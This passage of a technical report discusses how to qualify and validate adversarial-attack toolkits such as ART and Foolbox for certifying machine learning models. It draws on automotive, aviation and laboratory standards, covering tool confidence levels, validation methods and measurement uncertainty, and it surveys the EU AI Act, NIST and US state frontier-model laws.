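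However, an AIBOM describes the product, and one product may go through many tests, so it seems more practical to keep each test record in a separate file and have the AIBOM refer to it by the file's hash. Both should include the model's hash, so that a reader can confirm that the laboratory tested the model the developer is selling.

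## What certifiers and regulators ask of a test tool

A complete test record lets somebody else repeat a test, but it doesn't show that the tool was good enough to rely on. Safety standards for cars, aircraft and trains address this problem through tool qualification, which covers compilers, code checkers and test programs. *Industrial-Strength Model-Based Testing* (2013), a paper on automatic test generation, explains that qualification is needed because an undetected failure in the tool could mask errors in the system under test. AI laws and standards provide much less guidance on tools, so a certifier who wants rules for an attack toolkit has to borrow most of them from those safety standards.

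### Rating a tool under ISO 26262

ISO 26262 is the car industry's standard for functional safety, which means the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electronics. Clause 11 of its part 8 deals with confidence in software tools. The company first lists what it uses each tool for and how the tool could go wrong in that use. It then gives two ratings, which ZVEI's *Best Practice Guideline*, from the German electrical industry's association, explains:

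- Tool impact (TI) is about whether a malfunction could introduce an error into the product or fail to detect one. The rating is TI1 if the company can argue that neither is possible, and TI2 otherwise.
- Tool error detection (TD) is about whether something else would prevent or catch the malfunction. TD1 means high confidence that it would, TD2 means medium confidence, and TD3 covers the rest.

TÜV SÜD's *ISO 26262 Certificates for Tools*, a 2013 presentation by a German certification company, classifies every tool that tests or validates a product as TI2 and describes TD3 as detection by coincidence. Semiconductor Engineering's *Demystifying EDA Support for ISO 26262 Tool Qualification* objects to calling TD3 "low" confidence because the rating applies when nobody has made the case for a better one.

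Together the ratings give a tool confidence level (TCL). The name is misleading, since a higher level means that the tool needs more evidence.

| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A TCL1 tool needs no qualification. TCL2 and TCL3 tools do.

Strictly speaking, ISO 26262 may not apply to attack tests. *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues, 2019) points out that the standard covers malfunctions, while a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, covers deliberate attacks on vehicles. The paper still proposes including robustness to adversarial attacks in a model's software safety requirements. If a manufacturer does this, its attack toolkit helps show that the model meets a safety requirement, so clause 11 applies to the toolkit as it does to any other tool. For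 other products, a certifier can still use the clause 11 method as a template.

### The same toolkit with and without an expert

A laboratory might have no evidence of an image classifier's robustness except the results of an attack toolkit. If the toolkit misses a weakness, it has failed to detect an error, so its impact is TI2. Ordinary accuracy tests won't reveal the weakness because they use unaltered images, and a review of the model's code won't because the weakness is in the trained parameters. The error detection is therefore TD3, and the toolkit is TCL3.

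ZVEI gives almost the same example for a static analysis tool, which looks for faults in code without running it. If the tool can miss a type of error that no other test focuses on, ZVEI rates it TI2, TD3 and TCL3. Radlak and colleagues expect several machine learning tools to be rated TCL2 or TCL3, because other checks can't easily catch their errors. They add that the tools' complexity may make them hard to qualify.

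Now suppose independent experts also attack every system, including those that survived the toolkit. If the laboratory has high confidence that they would find whatever the toolkit missed, the rating improves to TD1 and the toolkit drops to TCL1. It then needs no qualification, even though the toolkit itself hasn't changed.

High confidence is hard to justify, though, because experts vary in skill and may run out of time. For a week of expert testing, TD2 seems a fairer rating unless the laboratory has measured how often its experts find planted weaknesses. The experts also have to search for new weaknesses themselves, because confirming the toolkit's successes can't reveal what it missed.

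Comparing results from a second toolkit looks like a cheaper safeguard, but two attack toolkits can fail in the same way. ZVEI accepts this kind of comparison for code generators, where a company generates the code twice with different tools, because both tools are unlikely to make the same error. Radlak and colleagues use a similar argument to rate the machine learning frameworks PyTorch and TensorFlow as TCL1. The argument is much weaker for attack toolkits, because Pintor and colleagues found that four of them discarded successful attacks in the same way. A defence that hides its gradients can also defeat PGD in every toolkit. A second toolkit may justify TD2 if the laboratory has checked that the two don't share code, defaults or attack type.

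The rating also depends on the safeguard staying in place. ZVEI warns that removing a redundant tool can invalidate the argument for a low TCL. *Who watches the watchers* (Bendisposto, 2014) describes this kind of change for ProB, a program that checks mathematical models of software. ProB began as a supplement to mathematical proof, but in 2009 Siemens started using it for data validation in place of custom proof procedures. A bug in ProB could then cause an error to go undetected, so validating the tool became mandatory. If a certifier drops expert testing to save money, its attack toolkit likewise goes from supplementing another check to replacing it.

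### Four ways to qualify a tool

ISO 26262 accepts four methods for qualifying a tool. How strongly it recommends each depends on the TCL and on the product's automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A, the least demanding, to D. The table gives TÜV SÜD's summary for TCL3 tools, based on the standard's first edition. The last column applies the methods to a public attack toolkit.

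| Method | ASIL A and B | ASIL C and D | Difficulty for an attack toolkit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increased confidence from use | Highly recommended | Recommended | Versions and uses change, and users rarely notice a missed weakness |
| Evaluation of the development process | Highly recommended | Recommended | Volunteers and research groups may have no documented process to audit |
| Validation of the tool | Recommended | Highly recommended | The laboratory needs test cases that match its own use |
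| Development under a safety standard | Recommended | Highly recommended | The code already exists, and its developers wrote it for research |

TÜV SÜD lists strict conditions for relying on the first method, which is based on earlier use. That use must have had the same purpose and a comparable environment, the tool's specification must not have changed, and somebody must have collected its known errors systematically. Thousands of people have used ART and Foolbox, but download counts and citations don't show whether these conditions were met.

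Past use is also weaker evidence for an attack toolkit than for a compiler. A compiler bug often makes a program crash or give a wrong answer, and somebody will report it. If an attack toolkit misses an adversarial example, the model looks robust, so the user has no reason to report a bug. Years without a bug report may therefore mean only that nobody checked for missed examples.

The second and fourth methods depend on how the developers worked. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) notes that automated-vehicle software often relies heavily on open-source tools and libraries that weren't developed to the standard's requirements. TÜV SÜD said in 2013 that no commercial tool in the car industry yet fully complied with ISO 26262. The standard allows a company to apply only the relevant parts. However, developers could follow a careful process and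 still produce an attack toolkit that contains a weak attack.

That leaves validation as the most useful method. According to TÜV SÜD, validation has to show that the tool meets its specified requirements, analyse any errors, and examine how the tool reacts to abnormal operating conditions. A public attack toolkit rarely comes with a requirement such as "finds at least 95% of the planted adversarial examples within ε", so the laboratory has to write one. Abnormal conditions would include a model that returns no gradient, a calculation that returns "not a number", and an interrupted connection to a hosted model. In each case, the toolkit should stop or mark the result as invalid, because an unmarked failure would count as evidence that the model is robust.

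Radlak and colleagues give an example of the evidence for a tool that manages machine learning projects: a defined development process, thousands of installations of the major version under evaluation, extensive unit tests, and an independently developed set of validation tests that covers all the tool's safety-related features. A popular attack toolkit might nearly meet the first three requirements. The independent validation tests are the hardest to supply and the most informative about weaknesses the toolkit misses.

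### Two validated checkers

*Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (Schmid, Schraufstetter et al., 2020) shows how such a validation works for NuSMV, an open-source model checker. A model checker searches a system's possible states for any that break a requirement. The system in this case was BMW's logic for switching a highly automated car to backup steering or brakes after a failure. It had seven connected parts and more than 6,000 possible combinations of states.

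Schmid and colleagues treated a missed violation as the critical error because it could leave a fault in the car, while a false alarm would only waste time. They identified two possible causes of a miss, a check that did not run and a requirement that someone had specified wrongly. To test for both, they reversed the expected outcome of a requirement that the system met, so that a working check would have to report a violation. They also introduced faults into the system model and its communication links, and restricted who could use the tool.

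A laboratory would do much the same with the known-answer tests described earlier, but attack toolkits are harder to validate. A model checker is meant to cover every case within its limits, so a single missed violation proves that something is wrong. An attack is a search that can miss adversarial examples even without a bug, so the laboratory also has to measure how often it misses them. Schmid and colleagues give no such rate, and their view that a subset of test cases is enough is hard to apply to attacks. They also write that only level 1 is adequate for safety-critical use, which conflicts with ZVEI and TÜV SÜD, who both describe how to qualify TCL2 and TCL3 tools.

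In *Bit-Precise Conformance Testing of Simulink Model Checkers*, Ishii, Tomita and colleagues (2026) measured how often Simulink Design Verifier, a commercial model checker, agreed with the simulator it should match. Of 2,168 small test cases, the 2020 version passed 94% and the 2025 version 96%. In a harder comparison with another model checker, the pass rate rose from 80% to 90%.

In the harder comparison, the new version of the commercial checker had a better pass rate than the old one but gave more wrong assurances. It wrongly declared a requirement satisfied in 101 cases, compared with 57 for the old version, because it ignored calculations that reached infinity. Many of the additional cases had ended without an answer in the old version.

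The other checker passed every test, but Ishii and colleagues had used failures in the first round to fix its bugs, and some of the team had helped develop it. Its perfect score is therefore weak evidence of how it would do on new cases. They also concede that their tests cover only ten basic components and that the simulator may have bugs.

A validation report for an attack toolkit should count runs that miss a planted weakness separately from runs that crash or time out. The tester knows to repeat those, but a run that finishes without finding the weakness looks like a pass. There should therefore be a separate limit on such misses, however high the toolkit's overall score.

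### Aircraft software and the stated use

Aviation classifies tools by what their failure could do and what other work they replace. Its standard for airborne software, DO-178C, sets out three criteria, and its companion, DO-330, describes the qualification process. According to LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications*, the first criterion covers tools whose output becomes part of the aircraft's software, and the third covers tools that could fail to detect an error within their intended use. AdaCore's *DO-330/ED-215* calls this third case the classic use of a verification tool.

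An attack toolkit falls under this third criterion as long as the certifier still does all its other testing. It falls under the second, stricter criterion if the certifier uses the toolkit's result to justify eliminating or reducing other verification or development work, such as dropping expert tests because the toolkit found nothing.

A tool's qualification level depends on which criterion it meets and how critical the software is. The levels run from 1, the most demanding, to 5. Under the second criterion, Rapita Systems lists level 4 for the two most critical classes of software and level 5 for the next two. Under the third criterion, the level is 5 for every class. So in aviation, the toolkit needs more evidence if it replaces other tests of highly critical software than if it only adds to them.

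As in the car industry, independent checks can remove the need for qualification. But *FTP 1055 Rev 3*, an informational paper on aeronautical software, states that when a tool could miss an error, verifying its output independently also has to include confirming the activity that the tool replaces. Checking that each reported adversarial example really fools the model would verify an attack toolkit's output but not its search. Somebody would also have to search for examples the toolkit didn't report.

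Both industries tie qualification to a stated use. Tietz, Schoepf and colleagues write in *A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework Deployable in Systems and Tools* (2021) that the user of a tool is fully responsible for qualifying it, and that the qualification applies to a specific application. The developer can help by providing a qualification kit that includes items such as requirements, user instructions, error messages and test reports. TÜV SÜD says that a tool certificate covers only the certified versions, and that users have to rate any use the manual doesn't list.

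This restriction suits attack toolkits well. A laboratory might validate one release of ART for white-box PGD attacks under ℓ∞, with 100 steps and ε up to 8/255, on deterministic image classifiers with usable gradients. The validation would not cover ℓ2 attacks, since the ranking of libraries in *AttackBench* changed sharply with the norm. It also would not cover the same classifier behind a random filter, where PGD might follow useless gradients. A laboratory's claim to use "a qualified version of ART" therefore means little unless the laboratory also states the use for which it qualified that version.

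### What a testing laboratory has to show

Tool qualification concerns the software, but the operator and the test method also affect the result. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, covers all three. It is voluntary unless a law, contract or certification scheme requires it. Accreditation bodies use it to decide whether a laboratory is competent to carry out particular tests.

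The standard requires laboratories to validate methods they developed themselves, non-standard methods, and standard methods they have modified or use outside their intended scope. A laboratory that runs a public toolkit still chooses the attacks, the settings, the test images and the rule for counting successes. Using the toolkit therefore doesn't by itself amount to following a standard test method, and the laboratory has to validate the whole procedure.

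Its suggestions for validation are easy to apply to attack tests. A laboratory can measure bias against a reference with a known value, vary the controlled settings, compare the method with another validated one, or take part in a comparison between laboratories. The reference could be a small model whose exact robust accuracy a solver has computed, for an image classifier, or a set of human-labelled responses, for a language-model scanner.

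The standard's note on commercial off-the-shelf software is a weak reason to skip this work. Under the note, such software can count as sufficiently validated if it is in general use and is used within its designed range. The note belongs to the requirements for managing data and information, so it suits a spreadsheet or a database better than the program that produces the measurement. Several of the faults described earlier were also in widely used attack libraries.

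The laboratory must also set competence requirements for its staff and monitor whether staff meet them. For attack tests, the tester has to recognise a missing gradient, a badly scaled input or a defence that needs a different objective, so a course on operating the toolkit would not be enough. A practical examination could include several models with hidden weaknesses and one on which the standard attack fails silently.

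Measurement uncertainty is the most awkward requirement. A laboratory has to evaluate it, or estimate it from theory and experience if a rigorous calculation isn't possible. Suppose a test on 1,000 images gives a robust accuracy of 58%, with a sampling error of about three percentage points either way, and the same attack overstated robust accuracy by up to four points on comparable reference models. Sampling error alone gives a range of 55% to 61%, which just meets a pass mark of 55%. Allowing for the attack's bias lowers the bottom of that range to about 51%, so the result no longer establishes a pass.

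The less the reference models resemble the product, the less reliable that correction is. The laboratory should therefore report the two kinds of uncertainty separately and agree beforehand on how they affect the verdict, since the standard requires a documented decision rule whenever a laboratory declares that a product meets a requirement.

### What AI rules say about attack tests

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, the most direct legal requirement, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Measures against attacks must, where appropriate, address adversarial examples, poisoned training data and attacks on confidentiality. The article doesn't set a perturbation budget or maximum attack success rate, name or approve an attack tool, or separately require that one be validated. The Act's documentation rules do require developers to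 describe their testing procedures and keep signed test reports.

The article is binding law, but developers don't have to comply with it yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, delayed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Cars follow a different route, because more detailed requirements for driver-assistance and automated-driving systems come from separate vehicle legislation, as Fernández Llorca and colleagues explain.

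European harmonised standards could fill in the technical detail. Following them is voluntary, but once the EU has published a standard's reference in the Official Journal, a developer who complies with it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been working on prEN 18229-2 for accuracy and robustness and prEN 18282 for cybersecurity. Both were still drafts at the end of 2025, and complying with a draft gives no such presumption. The delay to the standards was one of the European Commission's main reasons for proposing later dates for the legal requirements to apply.

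The international ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (2021) is a technical report that surveys assessment methods and sets no requirements. Part 2 (2023) is a standard for formal methods, which can produce provable bounds. A third part, on statistical methods, was still in preparation in 2025. The series is voluntary. Its published parts can help a laboratory choose a method, but they don't certify ART, Foolbox or any other toolkit.

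The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, comes closer to recommending tool validation. It recommends that organisations document their testing tools, evaluate whether their testing methods and metrics are effective, and assess the security and resilience of their AI systems. NIST's separate guide to adversarial machine learning defines common terms for attacks and defences. Both documents are voluntary, and neither sets a minimum detection rate for an attack tool.

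US state laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, regulate developers rather than the software used for testing. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which has applied since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that includes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. A reader who learns from a disclosure that an outside company carried out the tests still does not know which attacks its tools would have missed.

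### From research code to audit evidence

Public toolkits usually come with source code, examples and release notes, which are enough for many research projects. The table compares these materials with what a certifier would need, based on the combined requirements for tools and laboratories.

| Requirement | What research code usually supplies | Evidence that would fill the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | A list of attacks and supported frameworks | A written statement of the model types, threat model, settings and decisions for which the laboratory relies on the tool |
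| Known faults | Public bug reports and release notes | A review of which faults affect this use, with a test for each fix |
| Missed-weakness rate | Success rates on popular models, with no true value for comparison | Results on planted weaknesses and exactly solved models, with a confidence interval |
| Change control | Version numbers and a history of the code | A fixed version, an assessment of each update and a rule for when to repeat the validation |
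| Uncertainty | One score, sometimes with the variation between seeds | Separate estimates for sampling, repeated runs, attack weakness and judge errors |
| Tester competence | Tutorials and sample scripts | Practical tests on models with hidden weaknesses, and a record of who may run and interpret the attacks |
| Independence | Public code, often with tests by the same developers | Validation by people who built neither the tool nor the product, and a declaration of any interests |

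Toolkit developers could save laboratories a lot of duplicated work by supplying part of this evidence in a shared qualification kit. The kit might include reference models, planted weaknesses, expected results and tests for known bugs. Each laboratory could run it on its own installation, then add cases that resemble the products it certifies. But the developers could also tune the toolkit to the kit, as Ishii and colleagues' corrections to the second model checker illustrate, so each laboratory should keep some cases private.

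Of the items in the table, measuring the missed-weakness rate deserves the most money, because it requires cases that resemble the new product and have a known answer. A laboratory can reconstruct version numbers and write down its procedures fairly quickly, but finding such cases is much harder, and documentation cannot replace them.

The closest precedents come from outside AI security. TÜV SÜD offers certificates for development tools, and Schmid and colleagues document how they validated NuSMV for BMW. Neither precedent covers attack toolkits. A laboratory that claims to certify one should publish the tool's version, stated use and validation results, because the word "certified" alone doesn't convey them.

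### Would qualification freeze old attacks?

Critics of applying these rules to AI can point out that the rules were written for conventional software. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper with contributors from companies including Airbus, Renault and Thales, describes such software as essentially deterministic and machine learning as fundamentally stochastic. Tietz and colleagues go further and call determinism a prerequisite for qualifiable software. The white paper also lists robustness among the main obstacles to certification but leaves cybersecurity out of its scope.

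An attack that starts from random points doesn't fit this requirement neatly. It seems better to require a stable detection rate over many seeds than the same adversarial example every time.

The more serious worry is that qualification favors old tools, because a laboratory that has spent months validating one release has a reason to avoid the next. TÜV SÜD notes that tools often change and that a new version can require another audit of the developer. A certificate could then rest on a well-documented attack that competent attackers no longer use.

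However, a laboratory doesn't have to qualify every attack before running it. *FTP 1055 Rev 3* says that a tool needs no qualification if nobody uses it to establish compliance. The laboratory can therefore add a new attack to the test immediately as an extra search for weaknesses. Any adversarial example the attack finds counts once checked, but finding none doesn't count as evidence of robustness until the laboratory has validated the attack.

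Rules can also set a requirement without specifying every test. Fernández Llorca and colleagues describe a shift toward this approach in vehicle regulation. Older rules typically defined a few test conditions and a pass mark only for those. Newer rules for automated driving set requirements over a range of operating conditions, don't limit the possible test cases, and let authorities retest vehicles already on the market. An AI certificate could similarly require resistance to a stated type of attacker and let the laboratory update its attacks.

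Supporters of qualification are mainly concerned with responsibility. The open-source licences of ART and Foolbox disclaim any warranty, so a certifier can't expect their developers to answer for a missed weakness. The product's developer can say that an independent laboratory tested the product, and the laboratory can in turn say that it used the standard tool. Tietz and colleagues, like ZVEI, place responsibility on the tool's user, which in a certification test is the laboratory. In a qualification report, the laboratory has to state in advance which weaknesses it expects the tool to find and how it checked that the tool finds them.
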